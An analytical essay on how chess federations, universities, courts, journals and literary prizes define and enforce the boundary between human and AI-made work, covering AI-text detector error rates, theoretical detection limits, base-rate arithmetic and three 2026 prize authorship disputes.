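# How professions redraw the line between human and AI work when the two cannot be told apart

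## What a category boundary certifies, and what makes it enforceable

Schools, courts, scientific journals, chess federations, prize juries and music charts all have rules about what counts as a person's own work. Most of these rules date from a time when only a competent person could make a competent essay or song, so the work itself was decent evidence of who had made it. Now that generative AI can produce text, images, music and computer code on request, human-like features in a work are no longer enough to show that a human made it, as *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues. The institutions that keep these rules now have to work out what they were protecting and whether they can still protect it.

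A category boundary is a rule that determines which works or people may enter a class, prize, chart, record or profession. Boundaries matter because strangers rely on them. For example, an employer who reads "BA, History" on an application did not attend the seminars, so they trust the university to have withheld the degree from people who did not learn any history.

### What the categories promise

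Certification is most exact in chess. A player's rating expresses strength relative to other players, under a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted in 1970, according to Chess.com's guide *Elo Rating System*. FIDE's rating regulations that took effect in March 2024 include a table that converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half (FIDE, 2023). A player rated 200 points above an opponent should average 0.76 a game, and one rated 400 points above, 0.92. After each game the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 20 for most established adult players below 2400.

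Suppose a player rated 1800 beats a player rated 2000. The winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the winner secretly used a chess program, both ratings are now wrong. The loser also carries the error into the next tournament, where it slightly changes how many points every later opponent can gain.

A degree certifies learning. *Sector recognised standards*, published by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, bases awards on "demonstrated achievement of outcomes rather than years of study". QAA's *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree Awarding Bodies* (2024) also defines a qualification by the outcomes achieved. A student's essay is only evidence of this learning. A university assigns two thousand words on the causes of the First World War to find out whether the student can produce them,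 not because it needs the essay.

A journal article is supposed to report a reliable finding. Gieryn (1983) recounts in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that the sociologist Robert Merton described science as extending "certified" knowledge and credited this partly to a norm of organised scepticism. A court filing is supposed to contain an argument that a lawyer has checked. A prize certifies an achievement, and a chart position certifies that many people bought or played a song.

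These promises are about different things. Ratings, degrees and most prizes are statements about a person, so undisclosed AI work makes them false. A journal article is mainly a statement about the world, and a sound finding stays sound whoever drafted the paper. A court filing involves both, since the judge wants a correct argument and a lawyer who will answer for it. A music chart measures popularity, and an AI-made song with a million real listeners is popular, so a chart company that excludes it must be protecting something besides the chart's accuracy.

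### Process rules and product rules

A judge might forbid lawyers to write briefs with AI. This would be a process rule, meaning a rule about how someone made the work. The judge might also issue a product rule, which applies to the finished work, such as a requirement that every case a brief cites must exist.

A clerk with a legal database can enforce the citation requirement without knowing anything about the author. The ban is harder to enforce, for a logical rather than a technical reason. If two lawyers file identical briefs, one written by the lawyer and the other copied from a chatbot, any test that uses only the text must give both the same result. That is correct under the citation requirement but wrong under the ban, which only one of the lawyers has broken. To enforce the ban, the court needs evidence beyond the brief, such as a witness, a log or a confession. A detector, software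 that estimates from the work alone whether AI produced it, has the same limit. It can use patterns that AI writing happens to have, with errors in both directions, but it cannot observe how the brief was written.

People can reasonably care how a thing was made even when they cannot see the difference in the thing itself. *Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004) examines this kind of preference in consumer goods. Process information, such as how the workers who made a product were treated or whether a food was genetically modified, need not show up in the product. In trade law, food regulation and free-speech cases, policymakers and litigants had argued that such information was a presumptively illegitimate basis for telling products apart. Kysar found the distinction between process and product information "far too thin and formalistic" once one looks at why people care how things are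 made, and cited the once considerable demand for goods with a union label. By the same reasoning, a reader may reasonably want a novel that a person wrote. But enforcing that preference requires someone to know how the novel was written, just as a union label was reliable only if someone knew who worked in the workshop and under what conditions.

It is also hard to say what would break a process rule. According to *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026), calling a document either "AI-generated" or "human-generated" assumes a clear division of authorship that ordinary creative and scholarly work does not have. If a lawyer drafts a brief, has a chatbot tighten it, rejects half the changes and rewrites the rest, neither label clearly fits. By contrast, whether a case cited in the brief exists is a yes-or-no question.

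Product rules that are easy to check tend to cover little. A brief can cite only real cases and still be hopeless, and it takes another lawyer to find that out. Product rules also cannot guarantee anything about a person, however thorough the inspection, so even a flawless essay does not establish that the student learned anything.

### Why a perfect forgery should matter

Philosophers of art were arguing about indistinguishable works long before AI produced any. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman described a viewer who cannot see any difference between an original painting and a forgery, but knows from laboratory tests which is which. According to Irvin's restatement in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (2007), Goodman held that this knowledge matters even to someone who is only looking, because it changes how they ought to look. It gives them a reason to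 search for differences they cannot yet see, which trains the eye. Goodman expressly declined to argue that forgeries are worse paintings.

This answer transfers badly to text. It depends on a laboratory being able to tell the two objects apart, and on a physical difference that a more skilled viewer might one day see. No laboratory can tell two identical strings of characters apart, and there is no difference between them for a viewer to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that Goodman called painting "autographic", because an exact duplicate of a painting is not the genuine work, and called music and literature "allographic", because a correct performance or copy counts as the work whatever its history. A faithful copy of a novel is therefore the novel itself. Someone can still falsely claim to have written it, but that claim is separate from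 the text.

The philosopher Denis Dutton gives an answer that fits the AI case better. In *Artistic Crimes*, he imagines a listener, Smith, who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Smith loses his enthusiasm when a friend explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape, even though the sound has not changed. The novelist Arthur Koestler would have called Smith confused or a snob, since he thought a work's origin was extraneous to its merits. Dutton defends Smith because he was admiring a feat of playing that nobody had performed. On this account, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. The boundary can also change, since Dutton would not object to engineered tempos if listeners knew about them and could credit the engineers.

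Irvin doubts that achievement should matter so much. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who worked through a magnifying glass, remembering the rest of the canvas. The painter overcame more than one with good eyesight would have, and we may blame her less if two parts of the painting clash in style, but the clash is still a flaw. This is a good objection to Dutton's view as a theory of what makes paintings good, but a much weaker one to it as a theory of prizes, which juries award to honour somebody for doing something.

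Irvin also points out that an undetected forgery distorts people's judgement of genuine Vermeers, because they learn what a Vermeer looks like from the paintings that experts accept as his. In much the same way, an honest chess player's rating becomes inaccurate when they lose to a cheat.

### Professions defending their ground

Professions draw boundaries to serve their own interests as well as to keep their promises to strangers. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from non-science. He found it likely when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, exclude rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur", or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders. His best example is John Tyndall, who lectured for the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when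 contrasting it with the work of the clergy, but as abstract and pure when contrasting it with that of engineers, who many Britons believed had developed steam engines and telegraphs without the help of scientific research.

Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science has all the qualities Tyndall claimed for it. Tyndall chose which ones to emphasize based on the rival he was distinguishing science from. If professions treat AI the same way, they will define human work by emphasizing whatever machines currently seem to lack, and will change their definitions when machines acquire it.

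Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes the related idea of jurisdiction, a profession's authority to set the standards for a kind of work, perform it and judge the outcome. Professions compete for jurisdiction, and a review also titled *The system of professions* gives examples of how these contests end. Psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement with each other. Librarians turned cataloguing into written rules, and the work then passed down to clerical staff. The reviewer cautions that Abbott's theory can indicate where a contest will break out but not who will win it.

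Both ideas describe what professionals are doing about AI now. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), an interview study of academic peer review, 13 of 14 participants set their own limits on AI use. They generally accepted AI for grammar, organising thoughts or checking suspicious references, but kept the judgement of the paper for the human reviewer. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* and found a similar line among them, as they would delegate the form of a story more readily than its meaning.

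The line is sensible but hard to enforce. The AI tools that journalists used for research affected which sources and perspectives they saw, even before they began writing. Yu and colleagues conclude that neither the published story nor a human's approval of it readily reveals how those sources and perspectives were selected. Both professions have reserved for people the part of the work that outsiders are least able to observe.

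### The strategies

Institutions have tried seven main ways of drawing or defending the line.

- A ban excludes any work made with AI.
- A threshold rule allows some AI use and excludes work beyond a stated degree, for instance anything not "substantially human made".
- A separate division reserves a class for AI work, or for people working with AI.
- A disclosure rule permits AI on condition that the maker declares it.
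- Supervised conditions put the work in view of someone who can see what tools the maker is using.
- A responsible signer is a named person who answers for the work's faults, whoever or whatever produced it.
- A check on the result tests the work and leaves its maker out of the matter.

Bans, thresholds, separate divisions and disclosure rules are all process rules, so enforcing them requires a way to find out how the work was made. This can be supervision or a provenance record, which is evidence created while the work was being made, such as a camera's raw file or a series of dated drafts. Rules that make someone sign for the work, or that check the result, can work without either.

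### Four tests of a boundary

A category boundary is enforceable only if someone can notice a breach, and occasionally catching a culprit by luck is not enough. Han van Meegeren painted more than a dozen false Vermeers, Terborchs and de Hoochs, and an esteemed authority called one of them Vermeer's masterpiece. According to Dutton, suspicion of the paintings played no part in his exposure. One had ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, the Dutch authorities tried van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he confessed to forgery in his own defence. Some critics still refused to believe him.

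Enforcement can accuse innocent people, so a detector's detection rate is meaningless without its false positive rate, the share of human works it wrongly flags as AI. An examiner who accuses every student, for example, will catch every cheat. The base rate, the share of all entries that are AI-made, also matters because false alarms can outnumber true ones when few people cheat.

Someone unconstrained by conscience has reason to cheat whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in a hundred, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain to deter cheating. Institutions that cannot detect breaches therefore tend towards very heavy punishments, which also fall on the wrongly accused. Conscience holds many people to a rule, but a rule that relies on conscience alone puts them at a disadvantage when they compete with people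 who break it.

A rule that relies on AI's current weaknesses will soon stop working as AI improves. *What Makes Creation Human?* notes that emotional expression, once an obvious candidate for the human mark in music or writing, is less and less adequate for telling human and AI work apart. The requirement that every cited case must exist remains useful for longer, because an AI that stops inventing cases is complying with it. Some rules about process also last. In the Laws of Chess, FIDE's *Article 11* forbids players to use "any notes, sources of information or advice" during a game, and bars electronic devices that the arbiter has not approved. That wording covers advice from a friend or from a chess program of any strength, and an arbiter can keep phones out of the hall without knowing how strong their chess programs are.

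## Why the finished work often cannot show who made it

Calling human and AI work "indistinguishable" can mean three things. Readers and listeners may be unable to tell which is which, software may be unable to tell for a single essay or song, or software may be unable to tell even across a large collection, in which case nobody could estimate how much of it AI produced. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 largely supports the first claim for untrained people, supports the second under some conditions, and contradicts the third. The second matters most to schools and prize juries, because they have to decide about one person's work at a time.

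### What readers and listeners can tell

In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks, two of them entirely AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them to identify any that were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, reported that 97% failed. The tracks were rock music, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

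The 97% failure rate is decent evidence that ordinary listeners cannot be relied on to spot AI music, but it is less informative than it sounds. Deezer did not define failure in its announcement. If passing meant labelling all three tracks correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each would fail seven times in eight, and someone who assumed that all music is human would always fail. Respondents who score below chance probably share a wrong assumption, which is not the same as being unable to hear a difference. The test also used only one set of three tracks, and other songs might have changed the result.

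Admissions officers did somewhat better with essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five officers at an American public policy master's programme to rate up to 100 application essays each, from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.70, which means that if one AI essay and one human essay were picked at random, the officers would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI about seven times in ten. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

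The experiment checked the officers' judgments against those of an AI detector, GPTZero, so their score measures only how well they agreed with the software. GPTZero had classed nearly a third of the essays they suspected as something other than AI-written. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for other measures of quality. An applicant whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could therefore lose marks without anyone accusing them of using AI.

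Some readers do much better than this. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite research in which people with AI expertise successfully identified AI writing, though they doubt that there are enough such readers to screen everything. Pangram (2026), a company that sells an AI detector, recounts that a reader's social media post started the dispute over a 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize winner.

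### What software can tell about one text

Software may easily identify AI work that fools people. Deezer uses its own detector to label AI music, and in November 2025 it counted about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks arriving each day, though it gave no error rates. Text detectors, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly, score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold protects more human writers from false flags but lets more AI text through.

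Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. The passages included news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. The commercial detectors' highest error rates on human passages in any genre were 2.4% for GPTZero, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 0.75% for Pangram. The researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then scored, which favours the detectors. Pangram also did well when they used fixed thresholds.

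Later trials confirm that the best detectors rarely flag human writing. The research group Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19. Pangram and GPTZero also made no false flags on 200 human texts in a small check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that Originality.ai tends to over-flag, and it ranks Pangram first among seven detectors.

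The largest of these trials is by Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%).

Detectors are inconsistent at catching AI text. When Epoch AI gave three leading models short, plain requests, such as writing a story about a lost dog, none of the three detectors missed more than 2 of the 297 results. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite human-written abstracts by reducing each one to key points and expanding these into a new paragraph. The detector Pangram missed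 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

Both trials used the same version of Pangram, so an institution could quote either a near-perfect detection rate or a very poor one for the same product. The rewrites were shorter than Epoch AI's passages, started from human work and mostly came from different models, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

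### Why a good detector can suddenly fail

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, each only on one company's earlier models, and tested them on that company's next model. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 models, the detector caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But it caught only 27% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had moved furthest from that of their predecessors.

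Retraining detectors on each new model helps, but they still make errors. Detectors trained only on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, but people still submit text written with older models. The researchers then ran all 23 specialised detectors together and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged. This caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector made different mistakes. A single detector trained on examples from all 23 models wrongly flagged under 1% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

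Pangram retired the version used in these trials on 30 September 2026, so its current miss rates may be higher or lower. A detector's accuracy figure is useful only with a list of the AI models whose text it was tested on.

### Edited text and disputed verdicts

Most real cases mix human and AI work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After an AI model improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When the model instead wrote new abstracts from the bodies of the articles, Pangram flagged 97%. Pangram was evidently responding to AI wording in both cases, so a reader could not tell from a flag whether the author or the model had done the thinking.

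NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, got a more reassuring result for light editing. Its organisers asked a model to proofread or lightly copyedit passages from ten papers, and Pangram flagged none of them. Karr and colleagues had asked for a bigger change, a rewrite that sounded more human. The two results are compatible if text is more likely to be flagged when AI replaces more of its wording. Even then, a rule against more than "polishing" would be hard to enforce, because nobody has agreed where polishing ends. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes a similar claim about peer reviews.

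A detector's result also depends on its settings. Pangram divides a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage of windows it flags. A score of 100% therefore means that it flagged every window, though a person may have written some of the words in each. When NeurIPS reduced the windows to about 100 words, the share of the same submissions that scored at least 90%, and so looked like violations, fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

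Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles human after Pangram had labelled them all AI-generated. In more than a fifth of these cases, a writer accused on the basis of Pangram's result could cite GPTZero's in defence.

Writers who deliberately disguise AI text make detection harder. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram held up against the one disguising tool they tried. Karr and colleagues used a different tool a year later, and the two detectors then caught 4% or less of the AI texts. Findings like these led University of Florida researchers to give the harshest recent judgement, at a security conference, that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" (University of Florida, 2026). That seems right wherever cheats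 have time to prepare, although the trials on pre-ChatGPT writing suggest that detectors usually err by missing a cheat and only rarely by accusing someone falsely.

### The theoretical limit

Detectors could also fail for a reason that retraining would not fix. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text sets an upper limit on the AUROC of any possible detector. For any set of texts, such as all essays that contain a certain phrase, a human text and a machine text each have some probability of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if humans and the machine are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

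The limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector may flag only 1% of human work, it can catch at most 11% of AI work. The formula comes from averaging this limit on the share of AI work caught, capped at 100%, over all false positive rates from 0 to 1.

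With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is barely better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875, which is still too low for accusing people. Catching 90% of AI work while flagging 1% of human work requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better models write more like humans, which would reduce the total variation distance between human and AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments on small networks trained on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimated distance fell as the models grew, but they acknowledged that measuring it properly for real text is extremely hard.

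More recent results suggest that the limit is not yet the main obstacle. No detector can do better than TV allows, so a successful detector proves that TV is large. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites while set to flag 1% of human abstracts, so TV for those texts was about 0.96 or more. Pangram missed four in five of the same model's rewrites because it had not learned the differences between them and human abstracts. Such differences may not last, since someone who trains a model to imitate a particular group of writers is trying to remove them. But an AI company can add to them by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern, in its model's output.

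Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit looks much less severe when a detector has several samples, such as many posts from one social media account. If the samples come independently from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between a human batch and a machine batch approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC rises with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so a tenfold smaller distance requires about a hundred times as many. Longer texts help for a similar reason, and statistical cheating detection in chess also pools evidence from many moves.

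This works well when a bot writes everything on an account. It helps less when a prize receives only one story from each entrant. It also does not work for a student who writes three essays and generates the fourth with AI, because the batch then has two sources.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose a prize receives 7,800 entries and its detector catches 95% of AI work. If 5% of the entries are AI-made, 390 are AI-made and 7,410 are human. The table shows the detector's results at two false positive rates, first for this case and then for one where only 1% of entries are AI-made.

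| AI share of entries | False positive rate | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 371 | 7 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 371 | 74 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 74 | 8 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 74 | 77 | 51% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest entrants, about one in six of its flags will be wrong when AI work makes up 5% of entries. When AI work makes up only 1%, about half will be wrong, because there are fewer cheats to find but about as many honest entrants to flag by mistake.

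According to *DoPE* (2026), Vanderbilt University calculated in 2023 that a 1% error rate on 75,000 student papers would mean about 750 wrongful accusations a year. It then switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company.

Pangram would do far less damage at the 0.02% rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured. It would wrongly flag one or two of the prize's 7,410 human entrants, or about eight at the top of the confidence interval. But they measured that rate on scientific abstracts, and rates can vary between kinds of writing. In Epoch AI's trial, Originality.ai flagged about 1% of the human blog and scientific passages but 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or about 10%. At that rate, a short-story prize with as many human entrants would wrongly flag more than 700 people. This figure is rough because the fiction came from only a third of the 99 authors, but a prize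 would still be unwise to rely on an average across genres.

### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that many publicly available AI detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. The finding is still widely cited, but *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the 2023 study used a small dataset. Its result is best read as a finding about the detectors of that time.

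Isley and colleagues had much more data, with 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who took the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. These results are better evidence about current software than the 2023 study, though they come from one competitive programme whose applicants may write better English than most people working in a second language.

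Detectors can affect two groups unequally even when their error rates are the same for both. In the 2025 cycle GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If those flags are mostly correct, a larger share of international applicants used AI, and enforcement by detector would fall more heavily on them. Some probably used it to generate whole essays. Others may have worked out what they wanted to say and asked a chatbot to fix the English, and the experiment by Karr and colleagues suggests that a detector would often flag them too. This programme prohibited both uses, but an institution that permits help with language and relied on a detector would be accusing people who had followed its rules.

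### Counting AI work without identifying it

The prize's organisers could still estimate the AI share of their entries, even if they cannot safely act on any one flag. If they know the detector's error rates, they can use this formula:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example with 5% AI entries and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags about 445 of the 7,800 entries, or 5.7%. The formula gives an AI share of (5.7 − 1) / (95 − 1), which is 5%. The organisers know that about 390 entries are AI-made, but not which 74 of the 445 flagged authors are innocent.

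Researchers have estimated how much scientific writing involves AI. Nakajima and Mizuno cite one estimate that AI had modified as much as 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, and another that at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts were written with its help. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, analysed more than 5.2 million papers. They estimated the mixture of human and AI text that best fitted each group of papers, and found that AI content rose sharply from 2023 onward. They checked the trend with other methods, including a search for words that had become unusually common. They say their results are estimates for groups of papers, not judgements on individual manuscripts, and they could not distinguish polishing from the generation of whole passages.

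Comparisons over time are especially convincing, because a detector's constant error rate cannot explain a sudden rise in scores. NeurIPS ran Pangram on 159 papers accepted by another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. Among submissions to NeurIPS's own track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, the share scoring 50% or more rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026.

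Estimates for collections still depend on knowing what share of AI work the detector catches, and that share can fall when a new model appears. Suppose the prize's entrants switch to a new model and the detector now catches only 20% of AI work, roughly Pangram's rate for Muse-Glimmer. It would flag about 152 entries. Organisers who still assumed a 95% detection rate would conclude that AI had produced 1% of the entries, when the true share was 5%. To avoid this error, they would have to test the detector on text from each new model, and Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting it on older models too.

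## Proving authorship: drafts, detector scores and camera files

An estimate of how much AI work a prize receives doesn't help its organisers judge an accusation against a winner. They have to decide about one person and one story, usually in public and within weeks. Three literary prizes faced such accusations in 2026, and all three authors denied using AI. Two prizes kept their winners and the third dropped a novel from its longlist, but none of these outcomes establishes how the work was written.

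### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the prize's five regional winners, as it had every year since 2012 (Kejera, 2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*). One was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Six days later Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that it looked like "a 100% AI generated story". Much of the early case against Nazir concerned his dashes and his way of describing things as "not this, but that", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*.

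A researcher at Pangram then ran the prize's past winners through its detector. She found no sign of AI in stories from before 2025, but three of the five winners from 2026 appeared to be partly or wholly AI-made, Scroll.in reported. The three were Nazir's story, one by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, which scored 100%, and one by Sharon Aruparayil of India, which scored 88%.

Random errors would be unlikely to produce three flags among five winners. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of such stories at random, the chance of three or more errors in five would be about one in 100,000. At 10%, roughly Originality.ai's error rate on fiction in Epoch AI's trial, it would be just under one in a hundred. But the errors may not be random, since the same panel chose all five stories and may have favoured a style that confuses the detector. Even if some flags were correct, the pattern could not show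 which ones.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on its writers' word. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said on 19 May that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. She said that until a reliable test existed, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). She also objected to putting unpublished stories into AI checkers, citing concerns about consent and ownership. This is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but a weaker reason not to scan the winning stories, which Granta had already put online.

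Granta's publisher asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about Nazir's story. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though it picked out a few passages as likely human work. This is much weaker evidence than a score from a tested detector, because a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Rausing (2026), the publisher, acknowledged that the criticism of the stories might reflect AI bias, and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth.

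The Foundation spent the next month reviewing the winning stories without detectors. It interviewed the regional winners, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June it said it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories" (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Farook gave no standard of proof beyond being satisfied and listed the kinds of evidence without describing their contents, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the drafts were.

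In May the Foundation had expected accusers to produce reliable proof, but by June the writers were showing how they had worked. Aruparayil, for example, gave the Foundation material on her story's development, according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Such evidence is harder for some writers to provide. Nazir said he had completed six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before starting the next, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevented him from typing at a desk. Someone who works like this may leave few of the false starts a reviewer hopes to see.

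Granta's board decided to end all its external publishing partnerships, citing "our own editorial integrity". It acted before the Foundation published its clearance of the regional winners, since Farook's statement announcing the clearance already responded to Granta's change of policy. This makes it doubtful that the decision shows that clearance by a prize does not restore the industry's confidence, as Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) suggests. On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner.

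### The Prix Goncourt

On 25 September 2026 the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed *C'était ça ou mourir* from its longlist after accusations that its Haitian-Canadian author, Thélyson Orélien, had used AI (Reuters, *France's prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI*, 2026). Orélien denied it. A month later the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision on French radio, citing strong suspicions of AI use and revelations of plagiarism. He said everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026).

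Agreement between detectors is some evidence that they are right, since good detectors sometimes disagree. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because companies may train their detectors on similar text, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Interpreting a detector's score for a French novel also requires error rates measured on French fiction, which trials on English passages don't provide.

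The plagiarism claim is easier to test, because anyone can compare a passage with its alleged source. If it is correct, the academy had a good reason to drop the novel whether or not AI was involved. Claudel gave both reasons together, so it is unclear whether the academy would have dropped the novel over the detector results alone.

A low standard of proof is easier to defend here than in the Commonwealth case. No author has a right to a place on a longlist, and a jury may drop a book it no longer trusts. But the academy dropped this one in public, after Orélien had denied an accusation of dishonesty but failed to overcome it.

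### The Caine Prize

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter" (Murua (2026), in *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza wins Caine Prize for African Writing 2026*). Five days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that the AI detector Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem.

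Vara had also run every previous Caine winner and a story that Kundizeza published in 2021 through Pangram, which rated them all 100% human. According to BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), she thought the 2021 story was so different in tone that another person might have written it. Kundizeza replied that writers can change their style and improve a great deal in five years.

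Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, could test Vara's impression. James O'Sullivan, whom Global Voices quotes on the Nazir dispute, suggests counting very common words such as "the", "and" and "of" and comparing the counts with those from the author's other work. The method needs a fair amount of text from the same author. Even then, a mismatch would not show that AI caused it, because an editor, a new genre or years of practice could also change an author's style.

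The prize opened a review on the day the article appeared and announced the result a month later. It interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which had first published the story, and had an independent digital forensic investigator analyse his drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, four Word documents preceded the final submission and represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He worked on the story from April to June 2025 and communicated extensively with the poet who had inspired it. The review found "no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI", and the award stood.

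This finding is more modest than the Commonwealth Foundation's and closer to what drafts can support. A Word file's metadata can include when someone created and saved it and roughly how long it was open, but not where the sentences came from. A writer could ask a chatbot for a rough version, retype it and spend 27 hours revising it. Dates would rule out ChatGPT only if they fell before its release in November 2022. The dates also come from the computer's clock, which its owner can change, so emails held by a poet or a publisher are better evidence of timing.

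Entries for the 2027 Caine Prize opened on 23 November under new rules. Publishers must make an AI declaration for every story, and all shortlisted writers must make one too. The organisers also promised to give judges guidance and to publish a process for handling future concerns. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the policy excludes AI translations and AI-generated text, even text that a person has rewritten, but permits spelling and grammar tools. The organisers need a writer's consent before they run a detector.

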